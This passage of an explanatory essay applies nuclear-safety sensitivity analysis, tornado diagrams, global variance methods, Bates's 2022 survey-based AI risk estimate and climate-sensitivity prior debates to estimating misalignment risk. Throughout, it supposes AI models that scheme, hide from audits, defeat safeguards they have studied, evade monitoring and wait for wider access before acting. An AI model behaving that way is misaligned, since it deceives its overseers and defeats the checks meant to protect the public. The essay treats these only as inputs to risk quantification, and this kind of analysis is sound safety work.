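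One of the remaining assumptions might be how long the plant's batteries last without other power. Analysts often assume two to four hours, though the batteries would probably last several hours longer if the operators switched off some equipment. The analysts replace each remaining assumption with a credible alternative and recalculate. An assumption is "key" if the alternative could push the result past a limit relevant to the decision. Analysts may start with a deliberately pessimistic value, because if the result stays within the limit, the assumption needs no further study. Whether an assumption is key therefore depends on the decision. An assumption that doubles the risk is not key if the doubled risk is still far below the limit.

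The owner can deal with a key assumption even if experts disagree about it. The analysts can study that part of the plant in more detail, or the owner can add safeguards, monitor the equipment more closely or introduce the change in stages. The owner can also redesign the change so that the result no longer depends on the uncertain part of the model.

The NRC expects plant owners to test only reasonable alternatives, meaning those that specialists broadly accept and that have a technical basis at least as sound as that of the assumption they would replace. This rule would help with interval priors if AI safety had broadly accepted views. But informed people defend priors for scheming of both 20% and 0.1%, and neither has a clearly sounder basis. Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes more from ignorance than from randomness, and will for some time, which makes it hard to rule out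 either figure.

NRC deliberately blurs the boundaries between its categories so that its reviewers can use judgement about results close to them. But when owners approve their own changes, they must either keep the calculated risk within the limit or submit the case to NRC. AI developers approve most of their own deployments, so the stricter rule is the closer parallel.

### Building a tornado diagram

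A tornado diagram presents the results of many such recalculations on one page. The analyst builds it as follows:

1. Choose a central value for every input, calculate the result and draw a vertical line there. This is the base case.
2. Choose a low and a high value for each input. The ranges should be equally plausible, for example by leaving out the lowest and highest 10% of the probability for each input.
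3. Set one input to its low value, keep the others at their central values and recalculate. Do the same with its high value, and draw a horizontal bar between the two results.
4. Repeat for every input and sort the bars, with the longest on top. The shape resembles a funnel cloud.

The following example estimates the risk that a model which has passed its audit causes serious harm. All of its inputs are invented. The audit is the one with a 30% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, and the prior is 2%, so the posterior is 0.64%. Suppose now that a misaligned model has a 50% chance of attempting serious harm and that safeguards fail to stop 10% of attempts. Then

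**risk = posterior × chance of an attempt × chance that safeguards fail**

which gives 0.64% × 0.5 × 0.1, or about 0.032%. The table lists the bars from top to bottom.

| Input | Base value | Range | Risk at the low end | Risk at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of misalignment | 2% | 0.1% to 20% | 0.0016% | 0.37% |
| Chance that safeguards fail | 10% | 1% to 30% | 0.0032% | 0.096% |
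| Audit's miss rate | 30% | 5% to 60% | 0.0054% | 0.064% |
| Chance of a harmful attempt | 50% | 10% to 90% | 0.0064% | 0.058% |

The false-alarm rate doesn't need a bar, because it hardly affects the risk after a clean audit.

On a linear scale, the bars extend much further to the right of the base case than to the left, because the risk cannot fall below zero. The bar for the prior extends 0.33 percentage points to the right and 0.03 points to the left. A logarithmic scale shows the ratios. The risk changes by a factor of about 230 over the range for the prior, 30 for safeguards, 12 for the miss rate and 9 for the chance of an attempt. In this example, the order of the bars is the same on both scales.

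### Reading the bars

The prior has the longest bar, almost four times the length of the next one, which supports the complaint that the prior determines the answer. A developer who saw only this diagram might conclude that refining the prior would be most useful, even though there may be no practical way to do it. The developer can improve the safeguards, which have the second-longest bar.

Better safeguards also make the dispute over the prior less important. If the developer cut the chance that safeguards fail from 10% to 1%, the risk at the pessimists' prior of 20% would fall from 0.37% to 0.037%, close to the original base case. A plant owner does something similar when adding a safeguard to compensate for a key assumption that nobody can settle.

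This works only if the 1% holds against a schemer that has studied the safeguards, and not just against clumsy attempts in testing.

To find the key inputs, the analyst can draw the developer's acceptance threshold as a second vertical line. If the threshold is 0.1%, only the bar for the prior crosses the line. The bar for safeguards ends just below it, at 0.096%, and the other two end well below it. When the inputs are tested one at a time, the prior is the only key input by the NRC's definition. A developer who could rule out the higher priors might conclude from the diagram that the risk was acceptable.

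### Changing one input at a time

That conclusion would be unsafe, because the diagram never shows two inputs going wrong together. In each of these cases the prior stays at 2%:

- If safeguards fail 30% of the time and the miss rate is 60%, the risk is 0.19%.
- If safeguards fail 30% of the time and the chance of an attempt is 90%, it is 0.17%.
- If the miss rate is 60% and the chance of an attempt is 90%, it is 0.11%.

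Any two of the three inputs that looked harmless separately are enough to exceed the 0.1% threshold.

With all four inputs at the worst ends of their ranges, the risk is about 3.7%, ten times the highest value on the longest bar. With all four at the best ends, it is about 1 in 19 million. The diagram shows a range from 0.0016% to 0.37%, but the ratio between the highest and lowest risk is about 3,000 times larger when all four inputs vary together.

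The lengths of the bars also depend on the base case, so two analysts who agree about every range can draw quite different diagrams if they start from different central values. If the analyst had started from a prior of 20%, the bar for safeguards would have run from 0.037% to 1.1%, making it about eleven times as long as in the table and longer than the table's bar for the prior.

*How to avoid a perfunctory sensitivity analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) uses geometry to show how much an analyst can miss by changing one input at a time. Each input is one dimension of a box, scaled so that every range has the same length and the base case is at the centre. An analyst who changes one input at a time tests only points inside the largest ball that fits in the box. With two inputs, the ball fills 79% of the box. With four it fills 31%, and with ten it fills only 0.25%, so nearly all of the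 possible combinations are outside the ball, towards the corners. In the misalignment example, the box has sixteen corners, and none of the diagram's nine points is in a corner.

Saltelli and Annoni accept that changing one input at a time has advantages. The base case is usually the best-understood point in the model, and the analyst knows which input moved the result. The method is adequate if the model only adds its inputs together, because each input then has the same effect whatever the others are. A risk estimate multiplies its inputs, so the effect of changing one depends on the values of the others. In a later review of highly cited papers, Saltelli and co-authors judged that 42% had failed to explore the inputs properly.

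### Global methods

A global sensitivity analysis changes all the inputs at once. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution, draws many random combinations, calculates the result for each, and then works out which inputs account for the spread. (The same simulation also produces a distribution for the risk itself.)

For models with many inputs, Saltelli recommends a screening method devised by Max Morris that needs relatively few model runs. The analyst starts from many points in the box, moves one input at a time and compares the effects. An input whose effect varies greatly between starting points either interacts with other inputs or has a nonlinear effect. The analyst can fix an input at its central value if it has little effect anywhere in the box.

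For smaller models, he recommends variance-based methods, which use two measures for each input. Here *Y* is the result, *V* is variance (a measure of spread) and *E* is an average.

**First-order index of input *i* = *V*(*E*[*Y* given input *i*]) / *V*(*Y*)**

**Total index of input *i* = *E*(*V*[*Y* given every other input]) / *V*(*Y*)**

The first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the true value of an input alone. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if the analyst learned every other input, and it includes all of the input's interactions with the others. The input with the largest first-order index is the one most worth investigating, and the analyst can safely ignore any input whose total index is near zero.

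The next table gives both for the misalignment example, assuming that the four inputs are independent and that each is spread evenly over its range on a logarithmic scale. A prior between 0.1% and 1% is therefore as probable as one between 1% and 10%.

| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of misalignment | 20% | 71% |
| Chance that safeguards fail | 9% | 50% |
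| Audit's miss rate | 5% | 34% |
| Chance of a harmful attempt | 4% | 30% |

The first-order indices add up to 38% of the variance. The other 62% comes from interactions between inputs, which the tornado diagram can't show. The total indices add up to more than 100% because they count each interaction once for every input involved.

The prior still ranks first, but by less than the bars suggest. Learning the exact prior would still leave 80% of the variance on average, since most of the variance comes from cases where a high prior coincides with weak safeguards or a poor audit. The safeguards have a total index of 50% for the same reason. They matter most when the prior is high, which a diagram drawn at a prior of 2% barely shows.

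The result depends on the scale the analyst uses to measure risk. On a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 0.001% to 0.01% counts as much as a rise from 0.1% to 1%, the interactions almost disappear and the prior alone explains a little over half of the variance. That scale suits an analyst who wants to know how many orders of magnitude separate the experts, but a deployer concerned with expected harm should use the ordinary scale, because nearly all of that harm comes from the few worst combinations.

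Computing time is no longer a serious objection for a model this small. With N random samples and k inputs, the usual method of estimating both indices runs the model N(k + 2) times. A thousand samples and four inputs therefore require 6,000 runs, which a laptop can finish in well under a second. A detailed reactor model is much slower to run, which is one reason engineers still test its assumptions one at a time.

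### Who chooses the ranges

Global methods, like tornado diagrams, depend on the ranges the analyst selects. If the range for the prior were 1% to 5%, its bar would run from 0.016% to 0.082%, and the safeguards would have the longest bar. Even with the original range for the prior, the two bars would be almost equally long if the analyst thought a capable schemer might defeat the safeguards every time, because their bar would then extend to 0.32%. An input can look unimportant because it hardly affects the risk or because the analyst was overconfident about its value.

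A developer could use a tornado diagram to direct attention away from its safeguards by giving them a narrow range and the prior a wide one. The diagram would then suggest that the remaining risk was mostly a matter of philosophical disagreement. A report should therefore state where each range came from. A range for the miss rate from experiments on planted behaviours has a different standing from a range for the prior from a survey of opinions, even if the bars are the same length.

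Anthropic's August equation has the same form as this example, but the company gave its factors in words, so an outside reader would have to invent numbers to draw the tornado diagram. Publishing a low, central and high value for each factor would let readers redraw the diagram with their own ranges.

### Inputs that rise together

The table of indices relied on the assumption that the inputs were independent, which nuclear engineers have learned to distrust. Drouin and colleagues give the example of two valves of the same type, installed in parallel so that the system fails only if both fail to open. The average estimate of a valve's failure probability is 0.0015, so an analyst who treats the two estimates as independent multiplies them and gets about 2.3 in a million.

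But both estimates come from the same data. If that type of valve is less reliable than engineers thought, it is less reliable in both places. The analyst should therefore average the square of the uncertain probability, which is larger than the square of the average:

**average of *X*² = (average of *X*)² + variance of *X***

This gives 6.0 in a million, 2.7 times the first answer, and the variance of the result is about 50 times larger. The valves may still fail independently, with no shared cause of failure, but the engineers' uncertainties about them are connected.

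The audit miss rate and the safeguard failure rate both depend on an unknown of this kind, the schemer's skill at hiding. For illustration, suppose a schemer is equally likely to be clumsy or skilled. Audits miss 10% of clumsy schemers, and safeguards fail against 2% of their attempts. The figures for skilled schemers are 50% and 18%. The averages are still the base values of 30% and 10%, but the risk is 0.049%, about 1.5 times the 0.032% in the base case. The risk is higher because most schemers that pass the audit are skilled, so safeguards fail against about 15% of attempts by deployed models.

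Neither a tornado diagram nor a global analysis with independent inputs would show this. Nuclear analysts fix the problem by drawing the shared unknown once in each round of the simulation and using that value wherever it applies. For AI, the analyst would draw the schemer's skill first, then calculate the miss rate and the failure rate of safeguards from it. The tornado diagram would then have a separate bar for skill, and experiments on how well models can evade monitoring would be evidence about both rates.

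### Risks with no bar

A sensitivity analysis cannot show the effect of something missing from the model. The NRC describes the uncertainty from such omissions as difficult or impossible to measure, because nobody has analysed the risk involved. Its example is how management affects plant safety, which analysts have no accepted method for assessing. Where a method does exist, the plant's owner can extend the analysis. Otherwise the owner can use stricter limits or argue that the missing part is unimportant for the change being considered. That argument has to be more convincing when the calculated risk is close to the limit.

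The misalignment example omits risks such as harm that a model does inside the company before the audit is complete, and misalignment that someone planted deliberately. If the omitted risks had even a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, they would contribute three times the base-case risk, and no bar in the diagram would show it. To guard against such gaps, NRC's guide calls for monitoring after approval and a slower, phased introduction when the findings are more uncertain. The monitoring should let staff detect a decline in performance long before it endangers the public. An AI developer can similarly release a model to a few users first, though this gives little protection against a schemer that waits for wider access.

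## A 2022 forecast of AI catastrophe: one distribution over the uncertain inputs

An analyst who doesn't want to defend the ends of an interval can put a probability distribution on each uncertain input, combine the distributions and report the average. The simulation of the misalignment example did most of this. Its simulated risks have a mean of about 0.029%, close to the base case of 0.032%, but a median of only about 0.004%. Anyone reporting a single number has to choose between the mean and the median, and the best-documented attempt to apply the method to AI was followed by a dispute over that choice.

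### A chain of six steps

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay, the health economist Bates estimated the probability that an out-of-control AI permanently disempowers humanity. Bates wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that wanted arguments that could change its views on AI. The fund's own estimate was 15%, and it gave 3% as an example of a figure that would make it change direction.

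Bates looked for models that broke the risk into explicit steps and put a probability on each. The search found one, by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, and ten reviews that kept Carlsmith's structure but used different numbers. Carlsmith's 2021 model is a chain of six steps, all of which must happen for a catastrophe to occur. The probability of each step is conditional on the earlier ones, so

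**P(catastrophe) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given 1) × … × P(step 6 given 1 to 5)**

Carlsmith's figures gave about a 5% chance of AI catastrophe by 2070. Bates removed the deadline, assumed that someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), and excluded cases in which people deliberately use it to cause a catastrophe. These changes made Carlsmith's numbers unsuitable, so Bates surveyed readers of three online forums where people discuss AI risk. Of the 42 people who answered, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert.

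| Step, given the earlier ones | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI that looks attractive to deploy | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
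| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers almost everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the six** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| **Risk when asked directly** | **23.2%** | **39.1%** |

### How 18.7% became 1.6%

The respondents disagreed widely, which the averages in the table don't show. To account for this, Bates used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied in 2018 to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when reasonable estimates suggest there should be many. The simulation picks one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplies the answers to get one possible risk. It repeats this 5,000 times.

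The geometric mean of the 5,000 results was about 1.6%. Slightly more than half of them were below 3%, and about 5% were at or above 50%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world, but accepted that a pessimist could emphasise how bad the remaining worlds are.

Low answers have this effect because no later step in the chain can raise the product. If four steps have a probability of 60% and a fifth has 10%, the product is 1.3%, and it stays there even if the sixth step has a probability of 100%. When Bates replaced the survey with Carlsmith's figures, varied by no more than 1%, the result stayed close to Carlsmith's own, as expected with so little disagreement.

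Two choices of average explain the change from 18.7% to 1.6%. The survey averages in the table are geometric means of the odds. To compute one, the analyst multiplies *n* people's odds, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back to a probability. With arithmetic means, the product of the six steps is about 9.7%. The arithmetic mean of the simulated risks is about 9.6%. Apart from sampling error and missing answers, these two figures have to agree, because the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. So the uncertainty alone did not lower the arithmetic mean. The rest of the fall, from 9.6% to 1.6%, came from taking a geometric mean of the simulated risks.

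### Two inputs and three averages

A smaller example shows how much the averages can differ. Suppose the risk from a model is the chance that it has a harmful goal multiplied by the chance that safeguards then fail. An analyst thinks each chance is equally likely to be 2% or 50%. The arithmetic mean of each is 26%, and the geometric mean is 10%.

If the inputs are independent, there is a one in four chance that both are low, for a risk of 0.04%, and a one in four chance that both are high, for a risk of 25%. Otherwise one is low and one is high, and the risk is 1%. The median and geometric mean are therefore both 1%, but the arithmetic mean is 6.8%. Almost all of the arithmetic mean comes from the quarter of cases in which both inputs are high.

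Correlation changes the arithmetic mean through the covariance, which measures how far the inputs rise and fall together:

**mean of *XY* = (mean of *X*) × (mean of *Y*) + covariance of *X* and *Y***

| Relation between the inputs | Possible risks | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always opposite | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Independent | 0.04%, 1% or 25% | 6.8% | 1% |
| Always the same | 0.04% or 25% | 12.5% | 1% |

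The geometric mean is 1% in every row, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and the average of a sum doesn't depend on whether its terms are correlated. Using odds, as Bates did, changes the result only slightly. Reporting only the geometric mean therefore hides the danger that nuclear engineers found with their valves, that two estimates can be wrong in the same direction for the same reason.

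### The number a decision needs

The main objection to the 1.6% figure was that it is not the probability of catastrophe. If about 5% of the simulated worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, so it can't be 1.6%.

A commenter who worked for the foundation behind the contest, though not on the prizes, illustrated the point with a bet. Suppose the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with equal probability, and the bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. The arithmetic mean of the chances is 25%, so the bet is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of about 9%, which would make the bet look bad. People who refused such bets on that basis would miss out on money over time.

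The same reasoning applies to the example with two inputs. If a thousand developers each deployed a model in that situation, and the inputs were independent, about 68 deployments on average would end in serious harm. A developer who relied on the geometric mean would expect ten. Weighing expected harm against expected benefit requires the arithmetic mean. By that measure, Bates's survey gave roughly 10%, not far from the fund's 15%.

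The geometric mean of odds is useful for pooling several people's forecasts of the same event. It treats 99.99% as a much stronger claim than 99%, while the arithmetic mean barely distinguishes the two. The commenter proposed pooling the experts' estimates of each input with the geometric mean of odds, carrying the remaining uncertainty through the model, and basing action on the arithmetic mean of the results.

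Pooled estimates, however, are sensitive to the averaging method and to extreme answers. The group of sceptics put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, and the group of concerned forecasters put it at 25%. The arithmetic mean of these estimates is 12.6%, and the geometric mean, by odds, is 1.8%. If the sceptics had said 0.01%, the arithmetic mean would still be 12.5%, but the geometric mean would drop to 0.6%. The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the higher estimate, while a low enough estimate can pull the geometric mean arbitrarily close to zero. When Bates dropped the lowest tenth of the answers at another commenter's suggestion, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

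Bates replied that either average is only a snapshot of the full distribution, and compared relying on one to making trousers for the average person, who has slightly fewer than two legs. The essay's advice was to find out which kind of world we live in, because high-risk and low-risk worlds call for different policies.

This advice still holds despite the objection. In the independent version of the example, suppose deployment is worth 3 units and serious harm is a loss of 100. At a mean risk of 6.8%, the developer should not deploy and gains nothing. A developer who could first learn the true value of both inputs would deploy when the risk was 0.04% or 1% and hold back when it was 25%, for an average gain of about 1.7 units. This is the most the information could be worth, and the averaged risk alone would not show that it had any value.

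### Mixing one person's answers with another's

The simulation picks the answer for each step from a different person, so it treats the steps as independent. One reader illustrated the effect with two imaginary experts. The first gives each of the six steps a 10% probability, which makes the probability of catastrophe one in a million. The second gives each step 99%, which makes it 94%. Averaging their conclusions gives 47%, but mixing their answers at random gives a mean of 2.6%, because most combinations include several of the first expert's 10% answers.

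The right choice depends on why the experts disagree. If they differ on six unrelated facts, mixing is reasonable, since each may be right about some of them. But if one expert thinks AI is generally easy to control and the other doesn't, whoever is wrong about one step is probably wrong about the others too.

Bates found more correlation between survey answers than chance would produce, mostly involving the step about how hard alignment is, and considered it too weak to overturn the main result. But multiplying each respondent's own six answers gave an arithmetic mean of about 17%, compared with 9.6% for the simulation, which mixed answers from different respondents. The geometric mean rose only from 1.6% to 2.3%. If each respondent's answers belong together, someone using the simulation's arithmetic mean to estimate expected harm would have underestimated the risk by almost half.

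Multiplying six probabilities also lowers the estimate. If respondents had no idea about any step and answered 50% to all six, the product would be 1.6%, the same as the essay's headline estimate. If Bates had instead listed six independent ways for catastrophe to happen, the same answers would have given 98.4%. Some readers thought AI risk was closer to the second structure. Bates agreed that structure mattered and tried a four-step version, which made extremely low risks rarer but barely changed the geometric mean. A follow-up essay allowed either catastrophe or a solution to alignment to come first, which reduced the estimated risk by about a third.

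Forecasters of AI progress who publish distributions face the same problem. One team gave the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of its forecast for how fast AI would advance. A commenter argued that testing the basic assumptions would now be more useful than refining such ranges, because the assumptions largely determine the conclusion.

The meaning of a "low-risk world" also depends on which facts the analyst treats as settled first. The same uncertainty behind a 10% risk can be described as an even chance of 1% or 19%, or as a one in ten chance of 99.1% with 0.1% otherwise. The share of worlds with a risk below 3% therefore means little until the analyst has said what distinguishes one world from another. In Bates's simulation, worlds differ in whose answers were drawn, and the disagreement among the 42 people need not match any discoverable fact about AI.

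### Does averaging make the interval unnecessary?

If the inputs can be averaged, so can the prior. Advocates of precise priors argue that an analyst who can't decide between two priors already has a single prior, their weighted average. Suppose an analyst gives equal weight to a 2% and a 20% prior for misalignment, which average to 11%. The clean audit, with its 30% miss rate and 5% false-alarm rate, lowers this to 3.8%.

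The analyst could instead update the two priors separately, to 0.64% and 7.3%, and then average the results. This gives the same 3.8%, provided that the analyst also updates the weights. A clean audit is more probable under the 2% prior (93.7%) than under the 20% prior (82%), so the weight on the lower prior rises from 50% to 53%. On this view, an analyst who reports the interval from 0.64% to 7.3% still has to average its endpoints using the updated weights.

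Advocates of imprecise priors reply that the equal weights are as arbitrary as the priors were. If the weight on the 20% prior could be anything from 10% to 90%, the posterior after the clean audit ranges from 1.2% to 6.6%. The analyst could average over a distribution on the weights to get a single number, but would have to choose that distribution without evidence too.

Neither argument refutes the other, but averaging the priors does simplify the decision. If the developer's acceptance threshold is 5%, the posterior is below it unless the analyst gives the 20% prior more than about 68% of the weight. People who can't agree on a prior may still agree that the 20% prior deserves less than two-thirds of the weight. If they can't, they have at least narrowed their disagreement to that weight.

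In one online exchange, both sides tried to establish what would settle the matter. The defender of precise priors called it a very strong claim that no single prior could represent someone's knowledge, and said that anyone who made it should be able to point to a feature of that knowledge that no distribution captures. A coin with an unknown bias isn't an example, because a distribution over biases describes what the observer expects, even though no single bias does. If every bias is equally probable, the chance of heads starts at 50% and rises to 80% after three heads in a row, while for a coin known to be fair it stays at 50%. The defender also cited theorems that derive a single probability from conditions on consistent reasoning, or on bets that can't be exploited.

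The critic thought that giving a precise probability was the strong claim. They asked the defender how likely it is that, a thousand years from now, a superintelligence that originated on Earth will have values close to those of people alive today, and why that figure alone represents what we know. The defender gave no number and attributed the dispute to a disagreement over who had the burden of proof, but the critic did not accept this explanation. The critic also rejected the link between priors and bets, arguing that betting odds are a decision that a person derives from their beliefs.

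Philosophers who favour imprecise priors have a candidate for a feature of belief that a single prior leaves out. Suppose someone can't choose between a prize if a model turns out to be a schemer and the same prize if they win a lottery with a 5% chance. If their prior were exactly 5%, raising the lottery's chance to 6% would make them prefer it. Many people would still be unable to choose, which no single prior can explain.

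But this could also mean that the person has a prior and can't state it accurately. A third participant in the exchange listed the possibilities: the person has no precise prior, has one but doesn't use it, or can report only an approximation. This participant would treat all of them as imprecise in practice and would not commit permanently to any one written figure. That is sensible advice for audit reports, because a developer who publishes a prior of 2% can't tell readers which case applies, but can easily show what the result would have been with a prior of 5%.

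### More than one number for doom

Lohn has a different objection, that distributions impose a structure the analyst can rarely justify, such as a bell curve or equal probability across a range. Bates avoided assuming a shape by drawing on the respondents' actual answers, but this meant treating their disagreement as a measure of what is unknown.

Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers give three numbers that add up to one, which are certainty for, certainty against and ignorance. For example, suppose an observer has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for a star is 1/6, the evidence against is 2/6 and the ignorance is 3/6. A reasonable probability estimate is 1/3, because one of the three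 visible sides has a star. Lohn's probability is the evidence for divided by the total evidence for and against, so it does not depend on how much is unknown.

The extra answers could change what a disagreement seems to be about. The sceptics and the concerned forecasters might both have evidence for catastrophe of only 0.0005. If the sceptics had evidence against it of 0.4995 and the concerned group only 0.0015, their probabilities would be 0.1% and 25%, and they would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe. Lohn doubts that this was the case, because the concerned group found the arguments for catastrophe more persuasive, but nobody had asked the questions that would settle it. The two groups closely match those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which brought together 22 forecasters and domain experts who disagreed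 about the danger.

Combining several experts' triplets brings back the problem of arbitrary choices. In Lohn's example, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If they are instead certain that the rest is no catastrophe, Dempster's rule, which discards the conflict between them and rescales what remains, gives a Belief of 4.2%. Yager's rule, which counts the conflict as ignorance, gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with varied and sometimes strange results is an important shortcoming, and that experts have had more practice estimating probabilities. The two questions are useful even without combining the answers, because an audit team could ask them of each expert who supplies a prior and print the replies beside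 it.

The forum post *A case for nuanced risk assessment* argues that policymakers need the details of these distributions less than forecasters suppose. It recommends asking what level of risk a policymaker would find unacceptable and which events would warn of a catastrophe. The choice between the 1.6% and 9.6% figures from Bates's survey does not matter to a policymaker whose limit is 1 in 1,000, because both exceed it, but it does matter if the limit is 5%.

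## Climate sensitivity: a prior that set the upper tail

Equilibrium climate sensitivity, or S, is how much the Earth would warm in the long run if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Climate scientists can't measure S directly, so they infer it from indirect evidence. In the 2000s, many published estimates gave S more than a 5% chance of exceeding 6°C. Much of that chance came from the prior, and the dispute over the prior helped change how the field reports S.

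### Why the upper tail matters

In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put S between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, but did not estimate the probability that it lay outside that range. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gave the same range a probability of at least 66%, which left up to a one-in-three chance that S was lower or higher.

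High values of S account for a larger share of the expected damage than of the probability, because damage rises faster than temperature. Suppose damage grows with the square of warming, and S has a 90% chance of being 3°C and a 10% chance of being 6°C. The 6°C case then accounts for 31% of the expected damage. High values also have a disproportionate effect on estimates of misalignment risk.

Curry (2015), a climate scientist who often disputes mainstream assessments, agreed that the economic value of cutting emissions depends heavily on the upper tail, but rejected the argument that greater uncertainty about extreme warming makes action more urgent. On the other side, *A Climate Sensitivity Tail*, a blog post by dana1981 (2013), quoted Chris Colose's view that policymakers should not ignore the tail even if its probability is very low. Both positions depend on how much of the tail comes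 from evidence.

### Three uniform priors and one measurement

Researchers who wanted to keep their own opinions out of an estimate often used a uniform prior, which some called "ignorant". Annan and Hargreaves pointed out in a 2006 preprint, *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?*, that such a prior builds in strong assumptions. A uniform prior from 0 to 20°C gives S a 70% chance of exceeding 6°C before anyone has looked at the data. A prior from 0 to 10°C still gives a 40% chance, and makes S more than twice as likely to fall outside Charney's range as inside it.

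To see why the data did not correct these priors, it helps to know how scientists measure S. They often estimate a second quantity, the feedback parameter λ, which is the extra heat the Earth sheds to space for each degree of warming. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 3.7 watts per square metre, and the planet warms until it sheds that much more heat, so

**S = 3.7 / λ**

Annan and Hargreaves used a satellite-based estimate of λ whose error follows a bell curve. At a sensitivity of 10°C, λ is 0.37, and at 20°C it is 0.185. The difference is much smaller than the measurement error, so the satellite data can hardly distinguish the two sensitivities.

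The next table approximates the satellite result with a bell curve centred on 2.3 with a standard deviation of 0.7. Annan and Hargreaves designed the fourth prior to have greatly exaggerated tails. The last column gives the value that S has a 95% chance of falling below.

| Prior for S | Chance above 6°C before the data | Chance above 6°C after the data | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 10°C | 40% | 7% | 6.9°C |
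| Uniform, 0 to 20°C | 70% | 14% | 12°C |
| Uniform, 0 to 50°C | 88% | 23% | 34°C |
| Peak at 2.5°C, exaggerated tails | 15% | 1.4% | 4.2°C |

Every row uses the same measurement. Extending the range of the uniform prior adds high values that the data cannot rule out, which raises the upper limit. If the range had no end, the calculation would not produce a valid probability distribution.

Annan and Hargreaves also tried a prior based on a 1995 survey of climate experts, who could not have taken the satellite analysis into account because it appeared more than ten years later. With this prior, S had a 90% chance of lying between 1.2°C and 3.6°C. The prior with exaggerated tails widened the range only to between 1.3°C and 4.2°C. This prior still allowed a high answer, because data pointing to an S of about 9°C would have given a range of 6.4°C to 14.3°C.

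In *uniform prior dead at last* (2009), a blog post about the final version of the paper, Annan called priors with exaggerated tails "fairly pathological". Their probability falls so slowly at high values that, without a cut-off, the expected loss from even a tiny increase in carbon dioxide is infinite under some economists' assumptions about damage. More data of the same kind would not fix this, because the evidence against very high values levels off and never becomes conclusive. Even a prior that gives a reasonable 95% limit may therefore be unusable for someone who decides by expected harm.

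### Uniform in one quantity, uneven in another

A uniform prior also depends on which quantity the analyst chooses to be ignorant about. Suppose a person knows only that S is between 1°C and 10°C, which means that λ is between 0.37 and 3.7. If every value of S is equally probable, S has a 61% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. If every value of λ is equally probable, that chance is 14%. The upper half of the range for S, from 5.5°C to 10°C, takes up only 9% of the range for λ. In general,

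**density of S = density of λ × 3.7 / S²**

so a prior that is uniform in λ falls steeply as S increases. With the satellite data, it would give a 95% upper limit of about 3.2°C.

A person who used a uniform prior for whichever quantity they were estimating would contradict themselves. Annan and Hargreaves give the example of an unknown X measured as 2 with a standard error of 0.5. A uniform prior for X gives a 2.3% chance that X exceeds 3, but a uniform prior for X⁴ gives a 7.8% chance that X⁴ exceeds 81, which is the same event. Someone who accepted both figures would pay 0.97 for a bet that returns 1 if X is below 3, and 0.07 for a bet that returns 1 if X⁴ is above 81. They would pay 1.04 in total and get back 1 whatever the value of X.

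Misalignment estimates can have the same fault. An analyst who knows nothing about a model might give equal probability to "scheming" and "not scheming", for a 50% prior on scheming. Another might divide the probability equally among four possibilities (well behaved, flattering, cheating and scheming), for a prior of 25%. After the clean audit, with its 30% miss rate and 5% false-alarm rate, the first analyst's probability of scheming falls to 24%. The second's falls to 9.5% if flattering and cheating models pass as often as well-behaved ones.

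The Jeffreys prior, which Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1946, avoids the contradiction by giving consistent answers whether the analyst works with S or λ. After ten models with clean records, it gives the next model a 1 in 22 chance of misalignment, where the uniform prior gave 1 in 12. But the prior depends on how much information the data would carry at each value, so a change of instrument can change it without any change in what people know about the Earth. The researcher Nic Lewis has used "objective" methods of this kind to estimate climate sensitivity. Rice (2025), in *Climate Sensitivity*, admires the work but thinks Lewis should ask why it yields values lower than many experts find plausible.

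*Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2020) showed that many published estimates of climate sensitivity based on informal calculations are equivalent to Bayesian estimates with an unstated prior. Likewise, a developer who concludes from the audit above that the chance of misalignment is below 1% has assumed a prior below about 3%, whether or not the report gives one.

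### Updating a set of priors

Annan and Hargreaves recommended testing a range of reasonable priors when nobody is confident in a single one. Tomassini, Reichert and colleagues (2007) did this formally in *Robust Bayesian Uncertainty Analysis of Climate System Properties*, using the robust Bayesian analysis that software engineers apply to shutdown systems. They compared a simple climate model with surface temperatures from 1861 to 2003 and ocean heat measurements from 1955 to 2003. They then updated every prior that fitted between a lower and an upper curve, including the uniform prior and several experts' priors.

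With a uniform prior from 1°C to 10°C, S had a 16% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. Across all the priors tested, the chance ranged from 1% to 24%. Tomassini and colleagues warned against taking these exact figures too seriously and treated the spread as a measure of how much the prior mattered. Varying the assumed size of measurement errors and natural temperature swings hardly changed the main features of the estimate, so the uncertainty in the tail came largely from the prior. The ocean data narrowed the estimate considerably, so better ocean measurements would be worth having.

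### Combining evidence with separate errors

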